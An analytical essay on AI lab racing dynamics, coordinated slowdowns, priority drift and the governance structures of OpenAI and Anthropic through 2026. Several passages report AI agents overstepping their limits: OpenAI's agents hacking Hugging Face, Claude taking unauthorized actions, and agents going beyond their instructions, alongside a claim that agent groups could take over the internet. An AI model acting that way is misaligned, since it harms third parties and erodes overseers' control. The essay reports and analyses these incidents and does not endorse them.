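| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
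| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A bigger lead makes the outcome safer because the leader can take more precautions without being overtaken. This supports Anthropic's case for getting well ahead, but not for being slightly ahead or close behind. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 60%. If the best team withdraws, the gap between the top two shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 and the chance rises to 80%. If the second-best team withdraws instead, the gap grows to 0.3 and the chance falls to 40%. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept overtaking one another, and none has stayed ahead for long.

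The paper also finds that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In one case, two teams have complete enmity, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the winner's average safety level is one third, because closely matched teams take large risks.

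These results depend on the strong assumptions that the race has a single winner, that a lab cannot correct its mistakes in a second product launch, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. Anthropic's prospectus gives investors two different accounts of how safety affects its progress. The Standard's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes its description of a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", but Yeni Şafak quotes its warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. Both can be true of different measures, since making a model more reliable attracts customers, but waiting three months to test it may drive them away.

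The teams in the model also fear disaster equally. If one of two teams withdrew, the other would have no reason to hurry and would choose complete safety. Anthropic's fourth premise, that some competitors would be careless even without a race, contradicts this assumption. Whether a careful lab should compete therefore depends partly on whether its competitors are careless by nature or only under pressure.

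### Slowing down together

Both teams in the first case above would do better if they agreed on complete safety. The leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower could then break the agreement, choose a safety level just under 0.8, and win with a payoff of almost 0.8. A leader that expects this will cut its own precautions first. The agreement can hold only if each team can check on the other or someone punishes cheating.

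Many people inside the labs came to a similar view in 2026. On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures, including Dario Amodei's, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI supported the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argued that labs and governments had to prepare these tools in advance because they could not invent them in a crisis.

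The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had affected him "viscerally", and later said that developers might have to control the pace of progress to give society time to adapt. Researchers outside the labs had already gone further and proposed a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

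Amodei published his first essay on the subject on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also wrote that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps. Labs would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access.

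Antitrust law is one reason a lab cannot simply arrange the second step with its competitors. Competitors that agree to produce less usually harm customers, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead points out that fear of an investigation may discourage cooperation even if the labs would win in court, and proposes legal protection for genuine safety work. Amodei likewise wrote that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

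His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and safety thresholds that a lab must meet before going further. Under this law, the government could block unsafe models, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days, which gives some idea of how much less a lab will do on its own.

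The prospectus makes the same argument. From a close reading, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would admit evaluators by itself but saw little point in the other steps unless the whole industry took them. Kaplan had told Time in February that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Tech Trenches, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). The race model partly supports this, because a lab that slows down by more than its lead will probably lose it. But a lab with a lead of several months can slow down by several months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

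Ten days after his September essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it called its most powerful model yet, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. Dagens PS reported that the company said its call for a slower pace was largely about future models that could fully automate AI research. This is consistent with the essay, which defined pacing as taking enough time for safety and ruled out a halt to training. This distinction also meant Anthropic could call for a slowdown without delaying the product it was about to sell.

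### Who would gain from a slowdown

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's proposals would protect Anthropic and other established companies because new ones could not afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. According to the magazine, METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

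The charge has some merit. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to better models, but if all the labs slow down, customers have nowhere better to go and each lab saves money on training. Amodei himself writes that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". However, any workable agreement must be acceptable to the companies that sign it, so the benefit to incumbents does not prove that safety is a pretext.

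Other critics think the proposals ask too little of the labs. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI permanently, said in response to the November essay that Congress "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify a lab's voluntary delays, because only the lab knows its original schedule. Independent evaluators could verify the delays if they had full access.

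Trump's objection contradicts the charge of a cartel. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict limits could hurt Anthropic badly, because it has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times attributed the plan to a third motive, preserving American dominance.

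Whether a law protects incumbents depends on its details. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would base audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, which would spare small developers some of the cost. A start-up four months behind the leaders would gain from a rule that made the leaders wait 90 days, but it could go out of business if it had to pay for the same audits as Anthropic.

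## Whether a lab's priorities change as it grows

The case for a commercially successful safety lab depends on the lab keeping its priorities while it competes. Priority drift is a gradual change in how much an organisation will give up for its stated purpose, without any decision to change that purpose. A lab that has drifted still publishes the same mission statement, and its leaders may still believe in it, but they will give up less for it than they once did.

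Some other changes look much like drift from outside. A lab may decide to change course for a good reason that it can explain, such as experiments showing that a safeguard doesn't work. Circumstances can also change while priorities stay the same. Anthropic kept its first Claude model private in 2022 partly to avoid starting a race, and once ChatGPT was out, that concern gave it much less reason to wait. A lab can also hire thousands of salespeople without taking anything away from safety. These cases are hard to tell apart from drift in practice, because leaders whose priorities have slipped can nearly always find a reason for each decision, and may believe it.

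The best available test of a lab's priorities is how much revenue, or how much of its lead over competitors, it gives up for safety. The sacrifice has to be judged relative to the lab's size, since $100 million in sales is a tenth of revenue for a lab that sells $1 billion a year and about 0.1% for one that sells $80 billion. A purely commercial company would also hold back a product that might get it sued, so a delay is evidence of unusual priorities only if it goes further than that. And if models become more dangerous every year, a lab has to give up more every year to stay as careful as it was.

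### How priorities can slip

At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024. The founders left OpenAI over safety, but later recruits had other reasons to apply, including high pay and a famous product. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organisation's character comes from who applies, whom its managers choose and who stays. A lab known for safety should therefore keep attracting people who care about it, as Amodei says Anthropic does. But if a lab becomes better known for its products, it will attract people who mainly want to build products. Resignations over safety can speed this up, because the colleagues who stay are less concerned about it.

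Suppliers and investors can influence a lab without giving it orders. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that organisations tend to accommodate whoever controls something they cannot do without. For a lab, that means money and chips. This influence is hard to observe because a lab that quietly avoids a conflict leaves no record. There is at least one clear counterexample. In a public reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that he has continued to support limits on chip exports to China, although this has caused problems with partners on whom Anthropic depends heavily.

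Shares give employees a personal stake in each delay. If a delay lowers the share price by 5%, an employee with $5 million of shares loses $250,000. Because the loss is certain and the danger usually isn't, it is tempting, even for someone who isn't greedy, to ask for slightly stronger evidence of danger before speaking up. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, thezvi notes, which weakens the personal motive, but the charity also receives less if the price falls.

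Exceptions can also become habits. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 space shuttle disaster. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but engineers came to treat the damage as acceptable because the shuttle had returned safely each time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. They kept launching until a flight in cold weather killed all seven people on board. OpenAI's shortened tests resemble the early part of this story. The team that had a week to test GPT-4o decided not to work that way again, but within a year testers were complaining that they had only days.

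Written promises can weaken in a similar way. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, but Obsolete found that Anthropic had not defined the fourth in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that the promise was outdated because it had revised the policy in October 2024. Anthropic had documented that decision, but a lab can still drift through a series of documented decisions if each requires slightly less of it.

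### Evidence from microfinance

There are too few AI labs for a statistical study of how priorities change with growth. Microfinance lenders, which make very small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away, offer a much larger sample. Many began as charities and later became companies to raise more money. The best-known case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started as a non-profit and sold shares to the public in 2007, while charging interest of more than 80% a year.

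Critics feared that such lenders would move to better-off customers, because a $1,000 loan costs little more to administer than a $100 loan and earns ten times as much interest at the same rate. Researchers call this shift mission drift and often measure it by average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less.

Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 124 lenders in 49 countries in *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007). They found that a lender could make a profit while serving the poor, but profitability tended to conflict with serving the very poorest. Among lenders that dealt with individuals, the larger ones tended to make bigger loans. This was less true of those that lent to groups whose members were responsible for one another's debts. The study mostly compared different lenders, so it could not show that any one lender had changed.

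In *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), Roy Mersland and Reidar Øystein Strøm analyzed 11 years of data from rated lenders in many countries. Average loan size had not increased across the industry, but larger loans tended to go with higher profits per loan and higher costs. Becoming commercial evidently does not make mission drift inevitable, although pursuing profit seems to push lenders toward it.

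Loan size is an imperfect measure, because a lender's original customers may have prospered and started to borrow more. AI safety has no comparable measure. Microfinance lenders and AI labs also differ in whom they are meant to benefit. A microfinance lender was founded to help its customers, so it loses at least some business if it neglects them. A lab's safety work is meant to protect everyone, including billions of people who are not its customers and so cannot take their business elsewhere.

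### What the labs held back in 2026

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. Amodei wrote that releasing them to everyone would have made much more economic sense, and that the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

The cost of withholding Mythos, its best model, from most customers is hard to find in Anthropic's accounts. Its run-rate revenue more than tripled between February and May, while the model was withheld. Revenue might have grown even faster with a general release, but Anthropic was short of chips that spring and was rationing the models it already sold. Serving Mythos to everyone would have left fewer chips for its other models, so Anthropic probably lost less revenue than Amodei implies. It could also use the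 models itself from February, which protected its research from most of the effects of the delay.

Still, a company worried only about lawsuits might have waited a few weeks rather than four months, which is a long time in this industry. The restriction gave partners time to fix their software, although, according to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it.

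OpenAI paused some of its training in August, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in and partly because on 7 August an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. Smaller training jobs continued while staff strengthened the research systems and tested them for weaknesses.

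The two-week pause is weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities, because any company whose software had just broken into another company would want to repair its systems before carrying on, if only to avoid lawsuits. The hold on the largest run may have cost more, but OpenAI did not say how long it would last. On 3 September the company released GPT-6 Astra. Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

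When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Some of this work would have helped Anthropic commercially, since customers also want reliable and secure products, but it took people away from features the company could have sold.

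On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the release had been planned for October. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, a delay of roughly a month.

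OpenAI's decision to cancel a launch in September 2026 also has a commercial explanation. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so a model that does badly on such tests is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. However, OpenAI was under at least as much competitive pressure as in May 2024, when its safety staff had been unable to move the launch date of GPT-4o. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days before the decision, and OpenAI was on its way to missing its revenue target for the year. The cancellation is the opposite of what one would expect if the company's priorities had drifted steadily in one direction.

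OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, for which it had filed confidentially in June. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* links the decision to growing safety risks. A listing would have raised a lot of cash that OpenAI badly needed, but the company also had commercial reasons to wait, since investors were questioning its valuation and shares in AI companies fell sharply that autumn. The postponement is therefore weak evidence about OpenAI's safety priorities.

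### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, in January instead of November. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to an Associated Press report in WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was using the time to move technical staff to safety projects and to build computing systems that would better protect its model weights from theft. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

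Amodei called these delays costly but did not give a figure. At its run-rate of $81 billion, Anthropic sells about $9.3 billion in six weeks. If the next model would raise sales by a fifth and its release also slipped by six weeks, the company would lose about $1.9 billion, or 2.3% of a year's revenue. The pause on general releases could cost more, because it withholds finished models from paying customers and will last until the company's filters against misuse improve. But Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell.

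Anthropic also has a commercial reason to protect its weights, because they cost billions of dollars to develop and a thief could copy them in minutes. And the delay helps Amodei's campaign for a law on the pace of AI, because it shows that a leading company can wait without serious harm to its business.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) adds that the group's model probably underestimates the effect slightly. The six-week delay presumably has such a small effect because Anthropic's research continues, so the January run can use better methods than a November run could have. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so it has no reason to flatter Anthropic, but it takes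 the company's promised 14-day wait more seriously than the pretraining delay. The table gives the group's median estimates for waits of this kind.

| Wait before a new model can be used for capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, Anthropic's experiment | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, Amodei's proposed law | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

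The estimates are very uncertain. The first row applies if Anthropic keeps waiting throughout the period of rapid progress, and the second applies if the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Häggström (2026) is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that only six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, so six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

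These forecasts measure how much Anthropic's steps slow AI down, not how much the company gives up by taking them. A lab could sacrifice a lot and barely change the date when dangerous AI arrives. A six-week delay could also reduce danger without changing that date much, if it made the weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The price is a poor guide to what investors thought of the six-week delay, because the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Tech Trenches had taken a rise earlier that morning as a sign that investors did not see the delay as a drawback.

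Investors may also have known about it already. Anthropic's October prospectus disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay announced in November. That is probably right, because both accounts concern the pretraining of a new frontier model and the security of its weights, six weeks is more than a month, and an October decision to postpone a November start would fit both. But the November announcement added alignment as a reason, and reports on the prospectus do not give a start date. Anthropic could have postponed the run twice, but unless the company says so, it is safer to count only one delay.

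In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single lab would change who led the field without giving the world the broader discussion it needed (Quartz, 2026). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the company wanted to slow down at all and said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". By November, Anthropic was willing to accept a short delay alone, without any promise from its competitors. This is modest evidence against drift, or perhaps evidence that the summer's incidents had frightened its leaders.

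### What departing staff said

Delays and withheld models are cases where safety concerns at least partly prevailed, and Amodei's list of costly choices has the same bias. Besides Mythos, it includes strict filters on biology questions, which competitors use as a selling point against Claude, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He was replying to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, whose opposing list included Anthropic's compute deals, its heavy spending on automating AI research and a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws. Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better. thezvi accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. Neither list shows how often safety loses,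 because most such decisions are made in private.

Employees who resign are one of the few sources on those decisions. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024, wrote in January 2025 that he was terrified by the pace of AI development. He thought that no lab had solved alignment and that racing made it less likely that anyone would in time. Pachocki's essay made a similar point 20 months later, when he was still running research at OpenAI.

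The economist Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in The New York Times. Hitzig worried that OpenAI would come to depend on advertising income and then have strong reasons to weaken its rules on advertisements. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself and expected the first advertisements to follow the rules. The prediction was about how OpenAI's priorities would change later, so the early advertisements could not refute it. OpenAI answered that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's replies and that it would keep users' conversations private from advertisers.

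Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the same week. In a public letter, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not identify a decision that had gone wrong. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for Sharma's work, and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

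These departures came in the same month as the report that researchers had left OpenAI after disputes over compute and other resources. In September another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Amodei published his first essay on pacing soon afterwards and did not mention Coxon. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon's diagnosis on every point and disagreed only about what to do, since he did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Amodei admitted that Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less serious, and that researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside their models.

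A handful of resignations among thousands of employees cannot show how common these worries are. People who resign are usually more dissatisfied than those who stay, and may not know the reasons for decisions made above them. But they often give up shares they would have received by staying, which suggests they are sincere. Current employees have also expressed some of the same concerns. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by late 2026, describes each company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI.

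The complaints also differ. Adler and Coxon objected mainly to the speed of the whole industry, and a lab could deserve that criticism without having changed its priorities. Hitzig and Sharma described pressure that might change a lab's priorities. Sharma's letter is the closest to direct testimony that Anthropic's priorities changed, but it cites no specific decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave in to the pressure.

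## Whether ownership structures and written commitments hold a lab to its priorities

A lab's leaders may find it easier to resist pressure if they have bound themselves in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried this. Their charters and share terms determine who can appoint or dismiss directors, and their safety frameworks specify which safeguards they need before training or releasing certain models.

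| Device | What it rules out | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit control (OpenAI) | Putting profit ahead of the charity's purpose | The non-profit's board and state attorneys general | The board, if the attorneys general do not object |
| Capped profit (OpenAI, until 2025) | Paying investors more than a set multiple of their money | The non-profit's board | OpenAI and its investors, by agreement |
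| Public benefit corporation (both) | Ignoring the stated public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders, by vote |
| Trust that elects directors (Anthropic) | Investors choosing most of the board | The trustees | Very large majorities of shareholders |
| Founders' voting share (Anthropic) | Investors outvoting the founders | The founders | It ends after most founders leave |
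| Safety framework (both) | Going ahead without the safeguards it lists | Mainly the company itself | The company |

OpenAI's profit cap did little to relieve the pressure to release products, because a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Until returns reached the cap, which would have taken enormous success, investors gained as much from extra profit as in an ordinary company. The cap mainly determined who would get the wealth if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence. OpenAI relied on its non-profit board for everyday restraint.

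### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The directors had no legal duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains. Investors had no votes, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. Any four directors could replace the chief executive without anyone else's approval.

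On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive. They gave little explanation beyond saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public.

OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Thrive and other investors could not outvote the directors, but they could refuse to buy, and they spent the weekend pressing for his return.

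By Sunday night the talks had failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Hours later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at the company. On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

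Microsoft's offer made the threat credible. The employees could expect to keep their salaries, their colleagues and access to the same chips, whereas people who resign in protest usually risk their income and their work. Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and had rights to much of its technology. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But most of the staff would have carried on inside Microsoft, where the non-profit had no authority. The directors' claim could be true of a lab that closed and whose work ended there.

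Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Technology executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not rejoin the board until March 2024. The share sale went ahead early that year.

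The dispute may not have been about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal, attributed it to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Employees may have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or because the directors would not explain themselves, as well as to protect the value of their shares.

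The crisis is better evidence about who held power. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they depended on employees who could leave and on Microsoft, a supplier that could hire them. ChatGPT's success had greatly strengthened the position of both. A year earlier, employees had no share sale at an $86 billion valuation to lose, and Microsoft would have had less reason to offer jobs to the whole company.

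### What OpenAI's non-profit kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would own shares but no longer have control. Investors wanted a simpler structure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to provide up to $40 billion, but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

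The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have challenged the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, with other investors and employees owning the rest. The Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the old caps in exchange for an ordinary stake and a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

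The OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The Foundation's safety and security committee, led by Zico Kolter, can stop a release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of not opposing OpenAI's restructuring.

However, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman but not Kolter, also sat on the company's board at the start. If the company's board approves a risky product, largely the same people decide whether the Foundation should object. The Foundation's power to replace directors also has the same practical weakness as the old board's power to dismiss Altman, because staff and investors can still threaten to leave. The attorneys general may be a better check in this respect, since they do not need OpenAI's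 staff or money, but they can act only when OpenAI breaks the law or its agreements with them.

The public benefit form adds little enforcement. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose, and in a listed company they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's listing price, about 24,000 shares would have been enough. But a judge will normally accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and struck a balance that a reasonable person could approve.

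Benefit corporation status therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but seldom forces them to. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose, even if that lowers the value of their shares. A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and dropped the status the following year without announcing it.

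### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

During the OpenAI crisis, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. According to TIME, he said it could not. That was good news for investors, but it also implied that nobody at Anthropic could stop the company as abruptly as OpenAI's directors had tried to stop theirs.

Anthropic had set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust earlier that year. The company's outside lawyers explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust brings together experts in AI and ethics and would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. That power comes from a special class of shares that only the trust can hold, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal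 Reserve, became a trustee, Anthropic pointed out that the trustees own no shares in the company and receive no part of its profits. The trustees also choose their own successors.

In late 2023 the trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust could not remove the chief executive even once it had its full powers. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, still thought something like the OpenAI crisis was possible there. Anthropic later announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could remove one indirectly by electing directors willing to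 do so.

By its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic had five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the total on ordinary matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | The seven founders, through a company | 50.1% on ordinary matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
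| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain special matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | Generally none | Yes |

On ordinary matters, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes and decide by majority how to cast them, so four founders can outvote all the other shareholders. A fund with a tenth of the Class A votes would have about 5% of the total. Amazon and Google cannot vote their Class N shares. If they sell them to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally become voting Class A shares, but the founders keep their 50.1%.

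This arrangement protects Anthropic very well from shareholder pressure. At an ordinary listed company, investors who dislike an expensive delay can elect new directors, who can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's shareholders can only complain, sell or sue. In its filing, Anthropic warns them that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times. The founders have also pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so they personally have less to gain from a quick release than most founders.

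Critics reply that shareholders and the public now have to trust the founders instead. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* argues that the founders' control is meant to be "impregnable" and asks what would happen if the trustees decided the founders were no longer committed to safety. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. Anthropic's original plan already let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent.

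thezvi also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The people involved give some support to this view. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and when Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI safety researcher, though the trustees can seek expert advice, and experienced directors may be better than researchers at standing up to executives.

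The trust's power over Anthropic's board has even increased a founder's influence. That power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so the committee that nominates its directors does not have to be independent. Anthropic has used this exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

The structure works best when the founders want to be careful. If they postpone a model, as they did in November 2026, investors cannot vote to reverse the decision. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was unsafe, the trustees might have to replace directors and then face opposition from the founders, thousands of employees with valuable shares, and cloud companies that control much of Anthropic's compute. Amazon can influence Anthropic without voting because Anthropic runs its models in Amazon's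 data centres. No dispute between the founders and the trustees has become public, so outsiders don't know how willing the trustees are to use their power.

The founders' share will expire about three years after the number of remaining founders falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times, or 90 days after, according to Fortune. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so an investor seeking control would need more than one election to replace most of the directors the trust does not choose.

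### How much safety frameworks commit labs to

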